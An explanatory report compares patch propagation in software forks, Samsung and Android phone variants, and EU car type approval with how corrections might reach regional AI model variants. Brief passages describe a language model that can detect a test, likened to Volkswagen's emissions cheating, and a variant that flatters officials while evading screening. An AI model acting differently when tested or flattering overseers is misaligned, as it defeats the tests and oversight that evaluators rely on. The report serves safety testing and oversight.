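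Dogecoin's developers quickly fixed 11 of the 16 flaws reported to them, so a large part of the problem had probably been that they didn't know about the flaws. They gave priority to flaws with a number in the public register and put others on a to-do list, which suggests that they were also short of time. The developers of Bitcoin SV and Zcash acknowledged 17 flaws between them but showed no intention of fixing any yet. DigiByte's developers didn't respond to reports of 11 flaws, but they had kept pace with Bitcoin on other fixes, so a lack of response doesn't prove that a project is dead.

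Attackers can exploit such gaps with little effort. Yi and colleagues took a published attack on one Bitcoin flaw and, with minor changes, made it work on all five forks that still had the flaw.

In a much larger study, Lefeuvre and colleagues traced known flaws from 7,162 projects into 2.2 million forks, 1.7 million of which appeared to lack a fix in their latest version. Most of these are probably abandoned or personal copies. Only 1,364 of the forks met the researchers' standard for popularity, which was more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks) and more than ten forks of their own.

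The researchers then narrowed the search to severe flaws in popular, recently active forks and checked 195 cases by hand. In 135 of them (69%), the fix really was missing. That percentage measures the method's accuracy, since the researchers checked only cases it had flagged. Two forks supplied more than half of the cases. The researchers didn't test whether anyone could exploit the flaws.

The maintainers' answers are better evidence about causes, though only 13 replied. Nine confirmed the flaw and four said their fork wasn't vulnerable. The maintainers of Sony's community kernel for Xperia phones fixed theirs within days, but most of those who replied said they lacked the resources to do so. This is direct evidence of too little effort per fork, but it comes from a self-selected group.

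Most of this record predates capable coding agents, which could now do much of the work of finding security fixes and adapting them to a fork. The fork's maintainers would still have to run the agents and accept their changes.

### Phone makers with thousands of versions

Most forks have separate owners, whereas an AI company may control all its regional variants. Samsung is a closer match because it maintains many variants of its own software. In *50 Shades of Support*, Acar, Tuncay and colleagues (2024) collected about 367,000 update records from four phone makers and estimated that Samsung has to prepare about 20,000 variations of each security update to cover its models, countries and carriers.

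Samsung phones in some countries get security updates much more often, and sooner, than those in others. Among phones on Samsung's monthly schedule, those in the five countries with the most updates, including Luxembourg and India, received about 38 over roughly three years, each 18 to 21 days after Android's monthly patch date. Phones in the five countries with the fewest, all in Latin America and the Caribbean, received 15 to 17 over a similar period, about 50 days after the patch date.

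People in different countries buy different phones, so the gap between countries may partly come from the models sold there rather than from less effort on some regional versions. Zhang and colleagues checked a small sample of Samsung and Huawei phones and found that regional versions of the same model mostly got their fixes at the same time, with slight differences in about 10% of cases.

A company can still lose track of individual versions. Samsung listed the Galaxy Z Fold3 for monthly updates, and most versions received them. But four versions for American carriers had received none for almost ten months, which left them open to 142 known vulnerabilities, six of them critical.

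The number of versions doesn't predict the quality of support very well. Google, which supported only ten models at the time, updated its Pixel phones every month without delay. But Xiaomi's phones received an average of three security updates, compared with 16.5 for Samsung's, even though Xiaomi supported only 52 devices, a third as many as Samsung. How much a company chooses to spend on support matters too. *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026) extended the data to six makers and the end of 2024 and still found notable differences by maker, device type and region.

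Qualcomm's record suggests that shared ownership doesn't guarantee good communication. About 80% of Linux fixes took 100 days or more to get from Qualcomm's main 4.4 kernel to the version for particular chips. Fixes for flaws in Qualcomm's own code made the same step much faster. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the company understood those flaws because its own staff had analysed them, while Linux fixes arrived with no indication of their importance.

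Nearly half of the fixes in the study reached phones about 200 days or more after the first public patch. Some of the delay came from manufacturers no longer providing fixes for a phone. Xiaomi released new software for its Redmi 4 until March 2019 but stopped including security fixes in early 2018, less than a year after the phone came out.

### Many versions kept safely

In a software product line, developers maintain one core and make each product by choosing among its options. A German and a Japanese version of a program might differ only in settings for language, tax rules and paper size. When somebody fixes the core, each product gets the fix the next time developers build and release it, so nobody has to look for the faulty code in 20 copies.

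This works only if developers build the differences in as planned options and avoid quick changes to a single product. Many companies copy projects instead because it takes less work at first. A product line needs more design work, and a change to the core can break any product built from it. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since 20 on-off options allow over a million combinations. A product line may also reduce testing only modestly, as in the Testo simulations. Ramkisoen and colleagues point to research on a compromise in which developers keep separate copies but record which feature each piece of code belongs to.

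Android has moved partway towards a shared core. Since Android 10, Google has been able to update some components on phones from many makers without waiting for the maker or the carrier. When Acar and colleagues wrote, this covered 25 components. Fixes to anything else, including the kernel, still had to wait for the maker or the carrier.

Many Linux users don't want new features that might break their systems, so Linux developers maintain long-term versions for several years. They keep these versions safe by carrying fixes back to them, which they call backporting. *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how distributions such as Ubuntu, which package Linux for ordinary users, build on these versions.

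The developers use strict rules to keep the work manageable. A backported fix must solve a real problem and be at most 100 lines long, including the surrounding code. The developers also limit the number of long-term versions and set dates for ending support. Version 3.18 was not meant to be a long-term version, but they kept supporting it because so many phones used it. It had the worst delays of the four versions that Zhang and colleagues compared, with about a quarter of its fixes taking 100 days or more and one taking 954 days.

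It helps if the same person maintains two versions. Greg Kroah-Hartman maintains the long-term Linux versions and also helps to maintain Google's Android kernel. More than half of the fixes reached Google's kernel on or before the day they reached the long-term version. This arrangement depends on skilled maintainers who have time, and it doesn't help when they fail to recognise a fix as important. Linux's long-term maintainers initially passed over 17 of 37 fixes for flaws that Google later rated critical.

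### Correcting a model compared with patching code

An AI company with 20 regional variants has some large advantages over the owner of a fork. It should have a list of all the variants, and the same staff can work on them and the shared model. If it hosts the variants itself, it can replace them without waiting for users to install anything. It can also check all 20 for a known fault with little effort by rerunning the prompts that expose it.

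Fixing a regional model variant is harder than fixing forked software. A programmer can search a fork for the faulty lines and replace them. There is no such line for a model's tendency to give a polite warning and then explain how to commit a crime, because the tendency results from a very large number of weights, some of which regional post-training has changed.

Suppose s stands for the weights of the shared model and r for the changes made by regional post-training, so the variant's weights are

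v = s + r

The company retrains the shared model to remove the fault and gets new weights, s′. It can then repeat the regional training on s′. Like Qualcomm's merging of all of Google's changes, this brings in improvements that nobody had flagged as safety fixes. But the company must have kept the regional training data, and the new round of training may weaken the correction. Mixing in safety examples reduces that risk.

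The nearest equivalent to copying a patch is to add the difference between the two shared models to the variant:

v′ = v + (s′ − s)

This takes hardly any computing, and researchers have used similar arithmetic to transfer some learned behaviours between related models. But the effects of two changes to a network don't simply add up, so only testing can show whether the result has lost the correction, some of its Estonian, or neither. The variant must also descend from s and have the same architecture, so the method won't work if the company has since moved to a different kind of shared model.

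A third option is to train each variant separately against the defect. This can suit a defect specific to one variant, but a shared defect requires 20 training runs.

Many fixes don't require changing the weights. If all the variants send their answers through one filter, the company can change the filter's policy once. It can also edit the system prompts, although a new instruction may conflict with others in each country's prompt.

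| Where the fix goes | Work done once | Work repeated for each variant |
|---|---|---|
| Shared filter | Change the policy or retrain the filter | A short test in the local language |
| System prompts | Write the new instruction | Fit it to the local prompt and test it |
| Shared model | Retrain and test the model | Repeat the regional post-training, or add the weight difference, then test |
| Each variant's weights | Collect examples of the fault | Train and test |

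Suppose that rebuilding and testing one variant takes two person-weeks, so 20 variants would take 40. If changing a shared filter takes one person-week and testing it takes half a day per variant, the whole job takes three person-weeks. The company would have an obvious reason to fix as much as possible in the filter.

But filters have limits beyond their weakness in some languages. A filter that reads one message at a time can catch a poison recipe more easily than a habit of flattery or a slight political slant. Filters also leave the fault in the model, where a new attack may expose it. If a government runs its variant on its own computers with its own filters, an update to the company's filters never reaches it.

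The software record suggests that missed fixes would weaken safety most in variants built on old shared models. When a company releases a new model, it has to rebuild each regional version, keep repairing the old model underneath it, or let the version fall behind as the Android 8 phones did. A company could easily postpone rebuilding a small country's school app. Rebuilding every variant on a regular schedule would avoid much of this but would require regular retesting. Setting an end date for each old model would at least limit how many old models need repairs.

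No one seems to have published how long corrections take to reach regional AI variants. Each Android phone has a security patch level, a date that shows which monthly fixes it includes. An AI company could publish a similar patch date for each regional variant, along with the version of the shared model it comes from and the date of its last refusal test in the local language. The patch date wouldn't prove that a correction had survived the regional training, but a ministry could see if its variant was, for example, eight months behind.

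## How car makers certify many variants of one model

Phone makers largely decide for themselves how much to test each version of an update, but a car maker in Europe needs an official certificate before it can sell a new model. The procedure for getting one is called type approval, or homologation. One model may come with several bodies, a dozen engines and the steering wheel on either side, so European law lets the maker crash-test a few versions to represent the rest. The law also sets rules for when a changed car must be tested again.

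### Types, variants and versions

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) divides passenger cars into types, types into variants, and variants into versions. Cars of one type come from the same manufacturer and have the same essential body structure. A saloon and a coupé can belong to one type if they have the same floor and front section. Cars of one variant also share the kind of engine or motor, cylinder layout and number of driven axles. Cars of one version also share finer details, such as maximum laden weight, engine power, fuel, number of seats and exhaust emission level.

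A car for Estonia and a car for Portugal are the same version if they are technically the same. The country of sale, which defines a regional AI variant, does not make a car a different version. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, the maker gives each combination of type, variant and version a code of up to 75 characters, so an authority can look up exactly which cars an approval covers. If one version's approval becomes invalid, the other versions keep theirs.

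A car maker applies to one authority in one EU member state, and cannot apply in another if the first refuses. Laboratories designated by the authority then test cars that represent the type. An annex to *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* requires the maker to submit enough cars to properly check the different engines, gearboxes, bodies, door counts, steering wheel positions and equipment levels. The authority can demand access to the car's software. It must refuse a car that poses a serious safety risk, even if the car meets every requirement.

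Car makers pay fees to have each new type tested, so adding a type need not dilute the work on existing ones, provided the fees cover the cost and the authority can find the staff.

### Choosing the worst case

When many versions of a car share an approval, the laboratory tries to test the one most likely to fail, because if that one passes, the others should too.

The trade publication Interference Technology describes how laboratories choose which variants to test under UN Regulation No. 10, which limits electrical interference to and from vehicles. If an electronic part comes in several variants, a laboratory may test only the one that draws the most current from the battery, or the most complex one. For whole vehicles, it may need to test several cars because some options are never available together. The choice is harder for luxury cars, which can contain well over 150 electronic control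 modules.

The laboratory depends on the manufacturer to explain how the variants differ. Testers can't work this out from a part number such as B71X-VEU-12887, and without an explanation they often follow the rule "if in doubt, test it". So when nobody can justify the choice of a worst-case variant, the manufacturer pays for more tests. The approval file must also record why the laboratory chose the cars it tested, so that another engineer can check the reasoning later.

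### One side-impact test for six configurations

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 95* (2026) covers protection in side collisions. In the test, a 950 kg trolley with a crushable front hits a stationary car at 50 km/h, on the side where a dummy sits in the front seat. Among other limits, the dummy's ribs must not be pushed in by more than 42 mm, and the force on its pelvis must not exceed 6 kilonewtons. No door may open during the crash. Afterwards, at least one door per row of seats must open without tools, and no continuous fuel leak may exceed 30 grams a minute.

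A hypothetical hatchback is sold as a petrol car, a hybrid and an electric car, each in left-hand and right-hand drive, which makes six configurations. The petrol car has a reference mass of 1,350 kg, which is its empty weight plus 100 kg for the dummy and instruments.

The laboratory normally hits the driver's side of the car. If the two sides differ enough to affect the result, the authority can have the opposite side tested if it looks weaker, or accept the maker's evidence on how the two sides compare. The escape routes, fuel system and high-voltage system must be assessed for both driving positions, or for whichever position is worse. The right-hand-drive petrol car may therefore not need a separate crash test.

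The hybrid comes out a year later and weighs 90 kg more, an increase of 6.7%. Since this is below the regulation's 8% threshold, the laboratory may accept a partial test if nothing else important has changed. The electric car weighs 300 kg more, or 22%. If the authority judges that this would markedly affect the result, the maker has to crash another car. The maker must also show that the battery stays attached and doesn't catch fire or explode within an hour. Two full crashes and one partial test could then cover all six configurations.

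It isn't obvious which of these cars is the worst case, even in such a simple collision. If the trolley (mass m, speed v) and the car (mass M) move off together, the energy that goes into crushing them and their shared speed u are

E = ½ · mM/(m + M) · v² and u = mv/(m + M)

E is about 54 kilojoules and u about 21 km/h for the petrol car, compared with 58 kilojoules and 18 km/h for the electric car. The electric car is heavier, so it and the trolley have more energy to absorb, but the impact pushes the car sideways more slowly. Which difference matters more for the dummy's ribs depends on how the maker built the doors and where it put the battery, so an engineer who knew only the weights could pick the wrong car.

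Regulation No. 95, on side impacts, has its own definition of a vehicle type, based on features that could worsen the result of the crash, including the seats, the side-wall materials and the location of the battery. A difference that matters for one test can be irrelevant to another. For example, a louder exhaust makes a new version under the general European rules but doesn't affect how the car performs in a side impact.

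Carbon dioxide testing goes a step further. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2017), a maker can group similar cars into an "interpolation family". The laboratory tests the car that needs the most energy to drive the test cycle (H) and the one that needs the least (L). Weight, air resistance and tyres determine the energy needed, D, and the emissions C of any car in between follow from

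C = C_L + (C_H − C_L) · (D − D_L)/(D_H − D_L)

If the two tested cars emit 120 and 140 grams per kilometre, a car 40% of the way between them in energy demand gets a figure of 128 without a laboratory test. This works because emissions rise fairly steadily with energy demand when the engine stays the same.

### Changes and production checks

Under European Union rules, the maker must report any change to the recorded details without delay, and the authority decides how to handle it. If the car still complies and no test needs repeating, the authority issues new pages for the file, called a "revision". If the change requires further tests or inspections, the authority treats it as an "extension" of the approval. If the change is too large for an extension, the maker must apply for a new approval. AI developers, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves whether a change to a model warrants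 new testing.

The authority also checks that the factory keeps building the car it approved. It examines samples at the manufacturer's premises at least once every three years, unless the rules for a particular test set a different interval. For side-impact approvals, UNECE sets the normal interval between reviews of a factory's controls at two years. Seven years after the last update to a passenger car's file, the authority must verify that the type still complies with all the rules, though it doesn't have to repeat the original tests.

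Much of this checking guards against variation in manufacturing, such as a weak weld or a cheaper batch of steel. Copies of an AI model are identical, so the equivalent check is only whether the deployed version is the one the developer tested.

Production checks did not stop Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests. In September 2015, the company admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide had software that could recognise a test and reduce pollution while it ran. Researchers had found the difference between test and road emissions by measuring exhaust on American roads. The European law of 2018 makes such cheating harder by giving authorities access to software and algorithms. Laboratories may also set test conditions anywhere within the permitted range, and must choose them at random when they check production. A language model that can detect a test presents a similar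 problem, although it may have learned to do so without anyone at the company intending it.

### American self-certification and mutual recognition

In the United States, car makers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no authority has to approve a car's crash protection before sale. The government buys and tests some cars and can order recalls. Emissions are different, because makers need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before they can sell a car. Self-certification requires fewer officials before a launch and lets officials concentrate on the cars they are worried about, but a fault that only an outside test would reveal can reach customers.

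Most European countries, Japan and many others belong to a 1958 UN agreement, since revised (United Nations, 2016). If German officials approve a car's side-impact protection under Regulation No. 95, Japan must accept the approval without further testing or paperwork, as long as Japan applies that regulation and the approval meets the latest version. Countries may choose which UN regulations to apply and can keep their own rules as an alternative.

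This removes a lot of duplicate work, since one crash test can count in dozens of markets, but one authority's mistake can also affect all of them. Under the agreement's safeguard, a country that finds a car breaking the technical rules tells the authority that approved it. That authority then has three months to get the fault corrected or withdraw the approval. The deadline can be extended by up to three months if no other country objects. In the meantime, countries can ban sales of the car.

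AI testers are not ready for this kind of agreement, which requires different laboratories to get the same result from the same product. National AI institutes at first got different scores even on the same maths problems.

### What two sets of rules cost

The United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement, so a maker that wants to sell one model on both sides of the Atlantic must satisfy both sets of rules. According to Automotive Fleet, the Auto Alliance, an industry group, cited a European assessment that the differences act like a "trade tax" of 25% or more. The industry was lobbying for common rules, so it had reason to publicise this figure, which is an estimate of the effect on trade rather than of what a maker spends on adapting one model.

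The cost per car must vary with sales. If new lamps, bumpers, seat belts and crash tests for a second market cost $20 million (an invented figure), they add $100 to each car when the maker sells 200,000 there, and $10,000 when it sells 2,000. Few buyers would pay an extra $10,000, so the maker would probably stay out of the small market unless that market accepted tests done elsewhere.

To support the case for mutual recognition, the industry commissioned a study of how well cars built to each set of rules protect people in real crashes. The University of Michigan and partners in Sweden, France and Britain carried out the study, *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015). They built one statistical model of the risk of serious injury or death in European-regulated cars and another for American-regulated cars, then applied both to the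 same set of crashes so that differences in roads and driving wouldn't distort the comparison.

Cars built to European rules most likely protected people better in front and side crashes, while cars built to American rules most likely did better in rollovers. Flannagan and colleagues also found that European driver-side mirrors were better at preventing lane-change crashes. Planetizen's *Inferior US Vehicle Standard Threaten European Safety* puts the European advantage in front and side crashes at 33%.

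The estimates are uncertain. In one rollover comparison, Flannagan and colleagues predicted a risk of 6.7% for American cars and 10.3% for European ones, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 4.0 percentage points. If the two errors are independent, the gap of 3.6 points is smaller than its own standard deviation of about 4.7. They also compared the cars on the road in each region, not American and European versions of the same model, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gap comes from the rules.

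Even so, Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S., EU Vehicles Do Not Achieve Equivalent Levels Of Safety, Study Finds* called the results a blow to the industry's effort to have the U.S. and EU accept each other's rules. A car that passes one region's tests may be less safe by the other region's standards, even if its maker has tested it thoroughly.

### The EU–US statement of August 2025

The idea returned in August 2025, when the two sides said in a joint statement on trade that they intended to accept and recognise each other's car standards (European Commission, 2025). Kelley Blue Book, an American car-buying guide, noted that this seemed to allow a car that is legal in one market to be sold in the other, but that the rest of the clause was less clear and the terms were still being negotiated.

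Safety campaigners objected at once. In the European Transport Safety Council's *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe’s roads* (2025), the council's head, Antonio Avenoso, accused the EU of putting trade ahead of lives. He pointed to technologies that Europe requires, such as automated emergency braking. Europe has also had rules since the mid-2000s on how the front of a car must protect pedestrians, and the United States had no such requirement, according to Planetizen. The crash study looked at injuries to people inside cars, so even if it had found no difference, it would not have settled the objection about pedestrians.

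The European Commission has since described the deal more softly as "working together on car standards". In June 2026, the EU adopted two regulations to carry out its side of the deal, but these concerned tariffs, as EUbusiness reported in *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026). No European law yet seems to accept American safety standards in general.

### Cars with the same name in poorer markets

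Global NCAP and Latin NCAP are independent programmes that crash-test new cars and publish star ratings. They have repeatedly found that cars sold under the same model name can offer different levels of protection in different countries.

In 2017, Global NCAP gave the basic Indian version of the Renault Duster, which had no airbags, zero stars for adult protection. A version with a driver's airbag got three. Latin NCAP had given a Colombian-built Duster four stars in 2015. The Indian Renault Kwid got at most one star in 2016, while the Brazilian-built Kwid, which had a stronger body and four airbags, got three in 2017. The two programmes' tests were not identical, so a difference of one star may mean little.

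In 2020, Global NCAP crashed a new Nissan NP300 Hardbody from South Africa into a used Navara NP300 from Europe. The crash would probably have killed the driver of the new pickup and let the driver of the used one walk away. Despite the similar name, the Hardbody was an older design that Nissan had already replaced in Europe. The Hardbody resembles a regional AI variant that still runs on an old shared model after richer countries have moved to the new one.

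Price and law explain most of these gaps better than limited testing does. Renault's engineers knew without another crash test that a Duster with airbags protects people better than one without them, and the company was already selling the better equipment elsewhere. Indian buyers of the basic version were paying for a cheap car, and India did not require new models to pass a modern frontal crash test until October 2017, or require a driver's airbag until 2019.

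A lack of testing may still have helped the weaker versions stay on sale. Without an official crash test or published rating, buyers could not easily see what they were giving up for the lower price. So outside tests can improve a product even when its maker learns nothing new from them.

A small country's AI variant could likewise be less safe because the company chose an older model, left out a costly filter or never had to meet a local standard. More red-teaming would document that weakness but not fix it. Anyone comparing a variant with the shared model should therefore ask what the company decided to leave out, as well as how many hours it spent on testing.

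### Whether anyone can pick the worst AI variant

OpenAI already does something close to worst-case selection when it tests for dangerous abilities, because it uses a version of the model that almost never refuses.

No comparable method seems to exist for refusals or honesty. A car engineer can expect extra weight to change how a car performs in a crash, and a different radio not to. There is no equally obvious difference between the school maths training data that severely weakened one model's refusals and the film reviews that barely affected them. Clues such as the size of the training examples' gradients could help a developer decide which variants to test first, but they could not justify leaving the others untested.

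Interpolating between tested variants would be even riskier. Suppose a company tests one variant with very little regional training and another with a great deal, and both refuse 98% of harmful requests. Nobody has shown that a variant with an intermediate amount would do the same, let alone one trained on different material.

Testing an AI model doesn't destroy it, which gives AI developers an advantage over car makers. A crash laboratory picks a worst-case variant partly because each test destroys a car. An AI developer can run a short automated test on every variant and reserve its expert red-teamers for those that do badly.

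Suppose a developer has ten variants, and its red-teamers have time to test two. One variant gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in its local language, and each of the other nine to 4%. If the developer picks two at random, it has a 20% chance of including the worst one. If it first runs 100 prompts on each variant and picks the two with the most harmful answers, the chance rises to about 90%. People who speak the languages would have to check at least some of the 1,000 answers.

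The screening would miss any fault the 100 prompts don't test for, so a variant that had learned to flatter officials could get the best score of the ten and never be red-teamed.
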